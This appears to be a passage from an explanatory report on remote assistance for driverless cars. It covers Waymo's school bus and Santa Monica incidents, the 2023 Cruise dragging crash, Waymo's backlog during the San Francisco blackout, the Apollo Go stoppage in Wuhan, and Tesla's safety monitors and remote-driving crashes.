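It may seem to follow that a car which asks because it is unsure has no basis for judging the answer. But being unsure is not the same as knowing nothing. The Waymo had stopped, so its software must have given some weight to the possibility that the signals were on. A car can combine its own estimate with the agent's answer by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let p be the probability the car gives to the signals being on before it asks, and let e be the share of such questions that agents answer wrongly, whichever answer is correct. After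 a "No", the odds that the signals are on (the probability that they are, divided by the probability that they aren't) become

new odds = p / (1 − p) × e / (1 − e)

With an invented error rate of 2%, the results are as follows.

| Car's own estimate that the signals are on | After one "No" | After two independent "No"s |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 67% | 4% |

Whether the car should then drive on depends on how bad each mistake is. If passing a bus with its signals on is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should go only if the probability that the signals are on is below about 1%. By that standard, one "No" is not enough in any row of the table, even from an agent who is right 98% of the time. Two "No" answers would be enough in the first two rows.

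So the software can decide how to handle an agent's answer without establishing whether it is right, based on how confident its own estimate was beforehand, how often agents make mistakes on this type of question, and which mistake is worse. With a school bus, the car can accept a "Yes" at once, because a wrong one causes only a short wait. A "No" lets the car go, so the software could require a second agent to confirm it.

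A second agent may well make the same mistake as the first if both are looking at the same blurred video, with the same cars driving past. The second agent would do better if asked a different question, such as whether there is a stop sign on the side of the bus. The car could also wait and look again, since buses do not usually stay at a stop for long.

With extra checks, a car that does not act on an agent's "No" could get stuck behind a parked bus, and helping cars out of such situations is one of the main purposes of remote assistance. Waymo's agents would also have less time for each question if they had to answer twice as many. But only questions where a wrong answer could endanger someone would need confirming, and those are probably a small share of the total.

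The NTSB has not yet explained how the car's software used the agent's answer. The software may treat an agent's reply as final, or it may have combined the reply with its own estimate and still gone ahead. If it treats replies as final, Waymo's statement that a car can reject advice would be true for advice about where to drive but misleading for advice about how to interpret a scene.

### Waymo's defence and its crash record

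In response to the preliminary report, Waymo told KXAN, a local television station, that it appreciated the NTSB's work and would remain "a committed and collaborative party" to the investigation. The statement does not explain the agent's answer, but the NTSB restricts what parties to an open investigation may disclose.

Waymo's broader defence is that its cars rarely hurt people. According to the recall report, the school bus fault caused no collisions, and the pedestrian sensors kept working as the cars passed the buses. A spokesperson told The Independent that Waymo's cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks would predict. The company also cites a 90% lower rate of serious crashes.

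These figures can be accurate even if the cars are worse than people at stopping for school buses. Robotaxis rarely encounter stopped school buses, and a violation that hurts nobody does not appear in crash statistics. Koopman adds that miles driven with earlier software are weak evidence about faults introduced by a new release. Waymo's cars, for example, passed 100 million miles in July 2025, weeks before the release that introduced the fault.

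Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars commit school bus violations perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do. The district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 3,500 in the half of the school year in which Waymos committed 24. Waymos were therefore responsible for about 0.7% of the illegal passes. They did worse than average if they made up less than 0.7% of the traffic that met a stopped bus, and had ten times the average rate if they made up about 0.07%. A small robotaxi fleet in a large city could well make up less than 0.7%, but nobody outside Waymo can say how much less. In its letter, NHTSA asked for the figure that would settle this, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

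A reader replied to Koopman that cars that are much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations may still be worth accepting. That is a reasonable argument against banning robotaxis, but it does not explain why Waymo could not have kept its cars off the road in one city for about eight hours on school days while it worked on the problem.

### The collision in Santa Monica

Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger and was driving at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queued on the other side of the road and crossed quickly between that car and the SUV in front of it. The Waymo braked but hit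 her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

Shepardson reports that Waymo says the car detected her immediately and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. If so, the car's reaction probably spared her a worse injury. But the collision weakens the company's argument about school buses. Stop arms exist because children step out from where drivers can't see them, and even good sensors can't detect a child hidden behind a vehicle. The girl came from the car's left and had almost crossed its path when it hit her, so a slightly slower car might have missed her. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough, given the time of day and the children nearby.

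No remote agent could have prevented the collision. The situation didn't call for remote help until the girl appeared, and by then only braking could have made a difference.

After the car hit the girl, a remote agent in Novi, where the agent in the Austin case also worked, called 911. The agent later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. Moving a car that has just hit somebody is safe only if that person is clear of it, and the girl had got up and walked to the side of the road. NHTSA is reviewing the agent's response too.

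## When stopping and asking for help fails: Cruise in 2023 and the San Francisco blackout

Remote assistance works only if a car can stop safely and stay where it is until a person answers. In Santa Monica, the remote agent directed the Waymo to the kerb after the girl had got up and walked away. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled over after a collision without waiting for anyone to look, dragging a woman along the street. Two years later, Waymo's cars in the same city did wait for their remote staff, but so many requested help at once that some blocked the streets.

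### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a street in downtown San Francisco against the pedestrian signal. Oncoming traffic blocked her way, and she stopped in the road. A Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise paid for two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators after the crash, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash itself. Neither investigation covered Cruise's safety engineering. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with California's utilities regulator, and Koopman (2024) combined the two firms' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

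| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.7 | The woman stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to its video and audio |
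| 5.8 | It detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The car's software had lost track of the woman before the impact and mistook it for a side collision. Cruise had programmed the car to get out of traffic after a side collision, so although it was already stationary, it moved off after a twentieth of a second to find a better place to stop. It could have gone up to 100 feet, but it stopped after 20 because the woman's body was holding back a wheel, which the software registered as a fault in the car's movement.

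Koopman points out that a "minimal risk condition" is not necessarily the one with the least risk objectively. Staying stopped would have been safer for the woman, but the Cruise car moved again to reach a spot that would have been better for traffic. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone who might be underneath it.

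### What the remote staff could have done

Cruise's remote assistants worked for a contractor in Arizona. When they connected, the car had been dragging the woman for up to three seconds and would move for about four more. A driver in the car would have needed much of that time to respond to an alarm, and a remote assistant also had to make sense of slightly delayed video of a street hundreds of miles away. Even with a button that stopped the car at once, the assistant could probably have shortened only the last part of the dragging.

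Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw. According to notes a Cruise employee took about a week later, one remote assistant saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and heard the bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned about these two only after Cruise had laid off much of its staff. One declined an interview and the other did not respond.

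The software must have made the decision that led to the dragging, because nobody could have classed the crash in the twentieth of a second before the car moved. Notes from a meeting in which Cruise prepared to brief federal regulators contain a different explanation. According to a proposed answer in those notes, remote assistance had classed the crash as a "minor collision", and the car was designed to pull over after one. That would mean a human error set off the dragging.

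The label does matter to whether the staff would have prevented the dragging if the car had waited for them. They probably would have, because the woman's lower legs were visible in the car's left side camera throughout, and anyone who checked that view before approving a move would have seen them. But somebody on a team that had watched her hit the bonnet still described the crash as minor, and Koopman finds no explanation for that. Requiring staff approval therefore makes a car safe only if the staff know what to look for.

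Koopman also argues that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early, and that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact. He is convincing about the dragging, because a person in the car would have felt it run over something and would have had seven seconds to press the brake. It is less clear that a safety driver could have prevented the first impact. The car would have missed the woman if it had braked the instant she entered its lane, but no human driver could react in 0.78 seconds. A safety driver would have had to slow down earlier, on seeing a pedestrian stuck in the next lane with a car coming at her. Exponent thought at least some drivers would have braked or swerved.

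After the crash, a bystander called the emergency services. Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise did. Responders arrived eight minutes after the crash and used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep it still, and it did not move again. This was the only time the remote staff clearly protected the woman. Cruise managers rated the crash as minor for about two hours, and the dragging did not become widely known at the company until 3:45 a.m., when an engineer posted what the remote centre's data showed.

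Cruise's representatives then met regulators without mentioning the dragging. They played or tried to play a video of it, but a poor internet connection interrupted some showings. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and cut its workforce by 24%.

Koopman suggests that Cruise might have designed a car to move so quickly after a crash because its cars had been heavily criticized for stopping in the road. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists an occasion in 2023 when around ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. Those were also Cruise cars, and they blocked the road less than two months before the crash. Such criticism gives a company a reason to make its cars clear the lane before they ask for help.

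### The night the traffic lights went out

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly one-third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars can cross a dark intersection by themselves but sometimes wait for a remote agent to confirm that crossing is safe.

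For most of the afternoon this worked. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But at about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, the agents fell behind, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo attributes the surge to the scale of the outage, but it began within minutes of sunset, so darkness may have made unlit signals harder for the cars to recognise.

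Waymo told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. More than 96% of those stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and someone had to go and move the car in the rest. The total includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the backlog. But it also counts a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one.

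The city's records fill in some of that. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 separate incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In three of them, a Waymo held up the fire department:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | The first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it so that other crews could get in |
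| After 5:14 p.m. | A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, which arrived 40 minutes late |
| About 5:43 p.m. | A Waymo fully blocked a street that a crew needed to reach a working fire |

The backlog cannot have caused the obstruction at the substation, because the car was in the way more than two hours before the surge. The agency also concedes that it cannot cleanly separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the outage. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most were unrelated to robotaxis.

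A second human backup failed at the same time. Waymo runs a telephone line for police and firefighters who need a car moved. Dispatchers called it 31 times that afternoon and evening, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One waited for much of a 53-minute call. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The line had also failed in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without an effective response and a text message from the mayor got Waymo to act.

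Agents could have released most of the cars waiting at dark signals with a single answer each, but there were too few agents to answer in time. The staff who ran the service had more time to act. They knew of dark signals from about noon, and at about 3 p.m. they began recalling some cars because of power cuts at Waymo's own buildings, but they did not suspend the service until 5:55 p.m. Koopman, quoted by Fortune, called it an "operational management failure". The suspension did not clear the streets, because cars that were already stuck stayed there. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

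### Why a large enough staff runs out

A company that bases its staffing on ordinary days will usually assume that cars' requests for help are independent of each other. One car calling about a badly parked lorry doesn't make another more likely to call about a strange arrangement of cones.

If each car in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 asked for help once every half hour, at unrelated times, and each request took an agent 30 seconds, about 17 agents would be busy on average. Because the requests are independent, the standard deviation of the number of busy agents is the square root of the average, or about 4. A company with 29 agents, three standard deviations above the average, would almost never keep a car waiting, and one with 70 would seem to have far more than it needed.

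Now suppose that the power fails and all 1,000 cars ask at the same moment. The 70 agents answer 70 cars in the first 30 seconds and another 70 in the next. If N is the number of requests, s the time each one takes and A the number of agents, the wait for the last car is roughly

wait = N × s / A

which is 1,000 × 30 / 70, or about seven minutes. The average car waits more than three minutes, and 720 of them wait at least two. Nothing has gone wrong with the agents, who are working as fast as they did the day before.

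Growth makes this worse if the company staffs as though cars ask for help independently. Random variation in requests partly averages out across a large fleet, so a bigger company can run with fewer agents per car, which leaves it shorter of agents when a shared event such as a blackout makes many cars ask for help at once.

| Cars in the fleet | Agents needed for independent requests | Last car's wait if all ask at once |
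|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 | 206 | 24 minutes |

*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), a mathematical study of remote support for driverless vehicles, found that when requests arrive in batches, batch size affects performance more than the overall rate of requests does. In its model, each batch comes from a single car that sends several questions at once, but the study suggests that rapid bursts from many sources may behave similarly.

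The real event differed from the example because the cars did not all request help at once, and many requested it repeatedly. The day's total looks manageable. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second confirmation, the work would have come to about 58 hours. Seventy agents, the number Waymo gave for its whole service two months later, could have done that in 50 minutes. They also had other cities to cover, but the outage lasted all afternoon and evening. So either the requests came within a very short period, or each took far longer than 30 seconds, or something made the queue less efficient than it should have been.

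Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* how the third could happen. He noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an agent first answers a car at the back of a line, that car still cannot move until somebody answers the car at the front. A company that handles each car separately, in the order requests arrive, could end up with delays that cause further delays. Smith offers this as speculation, and Waymo's filing does not give the number of requests or how long agents took to answer them, which would help to test it.

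### What Waymo changed

Waymo described its confirmation requests as a precaution left over from its early deployment. It has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark intersections "more decisively". Its staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which reduces requests from there. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager admitted that the company "did not perform well" and said that a line of communication would always be open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The company has also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

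Cutting the number of requests is a better remedy than hiring enough agents for the worst hour of the year. Since wait depends on N × s / A, halving the requests does as much good as doubling the staff, and costs much less. But it also removes a check, since some of those confirmations may have stopped a car from entering an intersection it had misread. Waymo has published nothing that shows how often an agent answered "no".

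The fix is also specific to traffic lights. The next shared event might be an earthquake, a flood or a mobile network failure, and cars would then request help with a different problem or be unable to request it. Tandon and colleagues mention that several driverless cars pulled over as a precaution during a 2024 storm in Austin and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. San Francisco's agencies want the state to require companies to have emergency plans and test them in exercises with the city. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives would not say when the company would have more staff to respond, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

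A more general remedy is a time limit after which the car carries out a safe manoeuvre by itself, as Aurora requires of its trucks. Waymo's cars waited at the intersections until an agent replied, so a shortage of agents left streets blocked. Smith suggests that a car that can only pause in a live lane, where a human driver would not, should count as Level 3 instead of Level 4, because it still depends on a person to finish the job. He has been pressing SAE International for four years to set a minimum standard for a minimal risk condition.

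### Ambulances and fire engines

In March 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped in the path of an ambulance heading to the victims of a mass shooting. Tandon and colleagues report that first responders got into the car and steered it out of the way. By their count, the gunman killed three people and put 14 in hospital. Once again, the backup that worked was a public employee who happened to be there and had more urgent work to do. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, told the March hearing that the city's responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

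In a letter to developers dated 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the cars' design is not good enough even when nothing has broken. It told the companies to meet with it by the end of the month and bring solutions.

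The letter gives no numbers and names no company or incident, so it cannot show whether the problem is growing faster than the fleets. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) cites a recent case in which a Waymo in Dallas, in late May, partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to a burning apartment building.

The most useful point in the letter may be that emergency scenes are not "edge cases". Cruise's chief executive had used that phrase for the 2023 crash when he decided to keep the fleet on the road. A particular crash or shooting is rare, but a large fleet in a large city will meet emergencies every week. The letter does not mention remote staff. It calls for cars that can recognise an emergency scene and respond to it, which is the right priority for a car that drives into a scene without asking for help.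 For a car that has stopped and cannot work out where to go, the simplest remedy is still a person who answers quickly, and firefighters in San Francisco could not reach one by telephone.

### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

The largest comparable stoppage began in Wuhan, China, at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, when robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, started stopping on the roads. A traffic police officer said 100 or more cars stopped, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The police suspected a system failure, and Caixin Global (2026) reports that it triggered the cars' safety stops.

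Waymo's cars in San Francisco were working and requesting help, while the failure in Wuhan seems to have stopped the cars directly. But in both cities there were too few people to help. One passenger in Wuhan spent nearly two hours in a car that had stopped in the middle of a ring road, with lorries passing on both sides. His calls from the back-seat screen kept cutting off, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

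Wang (2026) writes in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that police reported no injuries, although videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars. China then suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

### When a stopped car is the safer one

Defenders of the current design can reply that a stopped car is usually much less dangerous than a moving one, so a car that cannot reliably detect what is around it should nearly always stop rather than continue driving. A stationary car cannot run anybody over, and at city speeds other drivers can normally see it and steer round it. The city's complaints about the blackout concern delays and obstruction, not people hurt by Waymo's cars.

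The reply holds when traffic is slow, the stopped car is easy to see and will soon be gone, and nobody urgently needs the space. It is weaker on a fast road, where a stationary car is itself a hazard. The Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia did not brake for one. It is also weaker when many cars stop together, because on a street with two lanes in each direction, traffic can get past one stopped car but not two side by side. Stopping protects people near the car but can harm people further away, such as a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late, and companies' crash statistics do not count that harm.

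How long a car should wait therefore depends on why it stopped. At a dark traffic light, waiting does more harm with each minute, and the car has a reasonable fallback: it can treat the light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to do. A limit of about 30 seconds would have kept many of Waymo's cars moving that night. The same limit would be disastrous for a car with somebody underneath it, which has to stay put until a person has looked, even if that takes an hour and blocks the street.

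The software must then identify which situation it is in, and the Cruise car's software did not. A rule that made cars wait only after serious collisions would have let the car drive on, because it had classified the impact as minor. The rule would have to cover any collision that might involve a person, even though this would leave some lanes blocked. Waymo also designs its cars to pull over after a collision without waiting for staff confirmation, so a pedestrian's safety may depend on whether the sensors can detect a person under the car.

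## Tesla's robotaxis: from safety monitors to remote driving

Tesla lets its remote staff drive a stuck robotaxi out, whereas Waymo has to send someone to retrieve the car if remote advice doesn't help. Tesla's robotaxi service began with an employee in every car, but some of its cars now have no steering wheel.

### From a dozen cars to a thousand

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y SUVs, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). The crash reports call this person a safety monitor. Within days, NHTSA was looking into apparent traffic violations by the cars.

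Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a critical newsletter that tallies federal crash data. Two crash reports from March still place a monitor in the car. The whole Austin fleet did not appear to be running without monitors until August, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) put the fleet in July at only roughly 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston.

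Tesla's robotaxi service then grew quickly. On 3 September Tesla put the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA opened an examination of how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). By late November Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, although riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026).

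On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but did not make clear whether that total includes supervised miles (Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). The fleet now drives about 230,400 miles a day, nearly three times its daily mileage a month and a half earlier, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). If the growth was steady, the cars drove about seven million of the ten million miles in that time. Motorhead's crash tally stops at the end of September, so it covers a much smaller service than today's.

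### What a monitor can do from the passenger seat

A safety driver sits with a foot near the brake, hands near the wheel and the mirrors set for that seat. Someone in the passenger seat of a Model Y has no pedals, can steer only by leaning across, and can reach little else except the central touchscreen. Neither Tesla's letter to Senator Markey nor its crash reports describe what controls a monitor had.

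The view ahead is nearly the same from both front seats, so an attentive monitor should notice most hazards about as soon as a safety driver would, but probably takes longer to act on them. Drivers at four manufacturers took 1.14 seconds on average to take over, with the wheel and brake in front of them. A monitor has to reach across or find a control on a screen, and at 30 mph the car travels 22 feet in every extra half second. Commanding a stop also doesn't let the monitor steer around a hazard.

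A monitor in the passenger seat has a worse view of the car's left side than a person in the driver's seat would. In January 2026 a robotaxi squeezed past a parked tow truck at 4 mph and hit the truck with its left mirror. The monitor had to judge the gap from the other side of the car, while a person in the driver's seat would have been right beside the mirror.

Accounts differ on where the monitors sat. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) places a monitor "behind the wheel" in both crashes, but the filings state only that a monitor was present. In both cases, the monitor asked remote staff to get the car moving. A trained employee at the wheel could presumably have driven it, so either the monitor was in the passenger seat or Tesla did not want monitors to drive.

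### Crashes with and without a monitor

Tesla redacted the description of every robotaxi crash it reported to NHTSA until May 2026, when it released all 17 descriptions to date. Electrek notes that no other company reporting crashes of automated driving systems had redacted every description. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the 17 descriptions. A monitor was on board in every crash.

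In eight of the 17 incidents, another road user ran into the robotaxi, usually from behind while it was standing still. Neither a monitor nor a safety driver could have done much about those. In two, a remote operator was driving. In the other seven, the robotaxi was driving itself when it hit something: kerbs, a pole, a chain, a trailer hitch, the tow truck and a dog that ran into the road. None of the descriptions mentions the monitor trying to prevent the contact.

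Two robotaxi collisions with chains allow an unusually direct comparison. In September 2025, a robotaxi in Austin with a monitor and a passenger on board turned into a car park at 6 mph and hit a metal chain across the entrance. The monitor did not prevent the collision. In May 2026, another robotaxi turned into a car park in Dallas at 5 mph and hit a chain across the entrance. Electrek describes the Dallas chain as thin, so a safety driver might have missed it too.

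Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a safety monitor and 24 without. The table gives crash rates where a usable mileage estimate exists. The last column shows how far chance alone could have shifted each rate (a 95% confidence interval).

| Period | Crashes | Approximate miles | Miles per crash | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on board, to mid-January 2026 | 15 | 800,000 | 53,000 | 32,000 to 95,000 |
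| Nobody on board, to July 2026 | 9 | 450,000 | 50,000 | 26,000 to 109,000 |
| Nobody on board, August and September 2026 | 15 | 1,500,000 | 100,000 | 61,000 to 179,000 |

All three ranges overlap, so the data cannot show whether removing the monitor made crashes more or less common. The driverless crash rate seems to have fallen, because miles grew faster than crashes. Motorhead stresses the number of crashes, which rose from three a month to nine in August and six in September.

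Even that is uncertain, because the mileage figures are estimates. The 800,000 miles are extrapolated from paid miles, and the driverless figures are interpolated between Tesla's announcements. The cars also did different work in each period, with newer software and more cities over time. Late reports can also change the crash count. The figure that circulated in early 2026, one crash per 57,000 miles, was based on 14 crashes because one from January had not yet been made public. NHTSA had already opened an audit of how promptly Tesla files its reports (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025).

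Comparisons with human drivers are even weaker, because Tesla has to report a car brushing a kerb at 2 mph and few people would. Fortune (2026) compared the robotaxis' rate of one crash every 57,000 miles with Tesla's own estimate that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis look four times worse. The injury figures also need careful reading. The federal data list one Dallas crash as a minor injury with hospitalisation. According to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, the car hit a pothole at 29 mph and a rider afterwards reported seeking medical care.

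### Driving a car from another building

Tesla (2026) set out its rules for remote staff in a letter to Senator Markey dated 26 March. Like Waymo's agents, they wait for requests from a car or a passenger and do not watch the cars. They can give advice, change the route, reboot a system or move the car a short way forwards or backwards. If all that fails, an operator can take direct control, but only if the car is going no faster than 2 mph and its software grants access. The software then limits the operator to 10 mph. The system also checks the connection quality before accepting any commands.

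Starting from a standstill is a sensible rule because the operator can take as long as necessary to look round before the car moves. Many drivers in takeover experiments fail because they don't have that time. The rule doesn't remove the difficulties that arise once the car is moving.

The remote operator sees the road after a short delay, and the car responds to the operator's commands after another. Tesla gave Markey's office no figure for the delay. If the round trip takes 0.3 seconds, about twice Waymo's one-way delay within the United States, a car going 10 mph travels 4.4 feet in that time. With a second to react and firm braking, a driver in the car would stop in about 20 feet and a remote driver in about 24. At 25 mph the delay alone would add 11 feet, so the 10 mph limit helps a lot.

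Delay affects steering differently. The operator turns the wheel, sees no effect and turns it further, then has to correct in the other direction because the car has turned too much. The 300-millisecond threshold that Markey's office cites comes from a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, and is not specific to cars moving at 10 mph, where there is more time to correct an error. A varying delay should be harder to handle than a steady one, because the operator can't learn to allow for it.

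A remote operator also sees less than a driver, who can lean forward or turn round to check a corner of the car. The operator sees only what the cameras cover, on a flat screen that makes distances harder to judge. The operator can't feel the car tilt or shake either, whereas someone in the car feels a front wheel start to climb a kerb and stops almost without thinking.

### Five collisions

Motorhead counts five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. These three have the fullest public descriptions:

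| Crash | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | 8 mph | The car would not move forward. The operator turned left across the street, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence |
| Austin, January 2026 | 9 mph | The monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator drove straight on and scraped a construction barricade |
| Houston, May 2026 | 2 mph | The operator was getting the car out of a dead end, went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump |

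The filings don't explain why the operators made these mistakes, but the details fit the limits of remote driving. In July the car climbed the kerb before it reached the fence, and a driver in the seat would have felt the bump. In January the car scraped its front left corner on the barricade, and clearance there is hard to judge on a screen. The stump is weaker evidence, since a driver in the car might also have missed it in the grass.

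Both Austin crashes happened within the 10 mph limit with a monitor on board, but neither the monitor nor the car's software stopped the remote operator in time. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that every company, including Tesla, gave assurances that its system would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. Direct control is evidently different, because an operator could drive a car into a fence even though the car would not go forward on its own.

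Crash reports include only crashes, so every remote intervention in Tesla's reports ended in a collision, as Electrek points out. Operators may also have driven cars out of trouble thousands of times and avoided a collision. Without the figures that Tesla withheld from Markey, nobody outside the company can calculate how often remote interventions end in a crash.

Remote operators were driving in five of the 43 crashes, though they must account for a tiny share of the miles. Even if they drove one mile in every hundred, which is surely far too many for a last resort, they would have crashed about 13 times as often per mile as the cars did otherwise. The comparison is harsh, because operators take over only in awkward places where the software could not continue, but it suggests that this backup adds a risk of its own.

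The remote operator's role is also easy to overlook in the data. Tesla listed its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, and two of the reports did not mark a remote operator in the field for that purpose. Someone counting from the data fields alone would have attributed those two crashes to the software. Motorhead found no remote driver at the controls in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. That is expected for Waymo, whose agents only give advice.

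### Tesla's case and the critics' case

Tesla's best argument is that a stuck car can do harm by staying where it is. Tesla says in its letter that direct control lets staff move a car promptly from "a compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to arrive. This is a serious point, because stopped Waymos held up the fire department during the San Francisco blackout, and clearing the way to a fire matters more than avoiding a scraped fender at 9 mph.

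The argument is even stronger for the Cybercab. First responders can't steer it out of an ambulance's path, as they did with a Waymo in Austin, so if its software is stuck, the remote operator may be the only person who can drive it away. A lost connection or a shortage of operators would then leave the car stranded. When Markey asked each company how many remote staff it had, Tesla named its two centres, in Austin and Palo Alto, but gave no number. Its fleet has since grown many times over.

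Tesla can also point out that its crashes have done little damage and that it started slowly. In April 2026 Elon Musk said the main limit on expansion was making sure everything was completely safe, O'Kane reports. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company's head of AI cited that record in July, putting the distance at more than 380,000 miles. The word "notable" excludes the tree stump and the Dallas chain, which is fair if the subject is serious harm. But a clean record over 380,000 miles rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one serious incident per 127,000 miles, and even that rate would be too high for a taxi driver.

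Electrek, often a harsh critic of Tesla, concedes that the unredacted reports made the company look better, because other drivers caused most of the early crashes (eight of 17, by Alvarez's classification). It still objects that the cars need rescuing. About a month after launch, one of Tesla's three cars in Houston ended up in a tree stump. One event can't establish a pattern, but the objection would be easy to answer if Tesla published how often its operators drive the cars.

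### Whether evidence about the monitors came first

Before removing its safety monitors, Tesla published nothing that would let an outsider estimate what share of the driving system's errors they caught. In January 2026 the public could not read what had happened in the crashes, because the descriptions were redacted. DSHR's Blog (2026) was still quoting complaints about the redactions a month after the first monitors had left.

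The safety record with monitors on board reflects the car and the monitor together, so it can't show how safe the car would be alone. If the monitors caught 80% of the car's dangerous failures, removing them would leave five times as many uncorrected. If they caught almost none, removing them would make little difference to safety, but they would have been a backup in name only for their passengers.

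Crashes did not obviously become more frequent after Tesla removed the monitors. This could be because the monitors had been catching little, because the software improved at the same time, or because Tesla sent the first driverless cars on easier trips. The crash reports can't separate these explanations, because they list only the failures that monitors failed to prevent. By March 2026, these included seven contacts that happened while the car was driving itself. If monitors prevented another seven, they caught 50% of such contacts, and if they prevented 28, they caught 80%.

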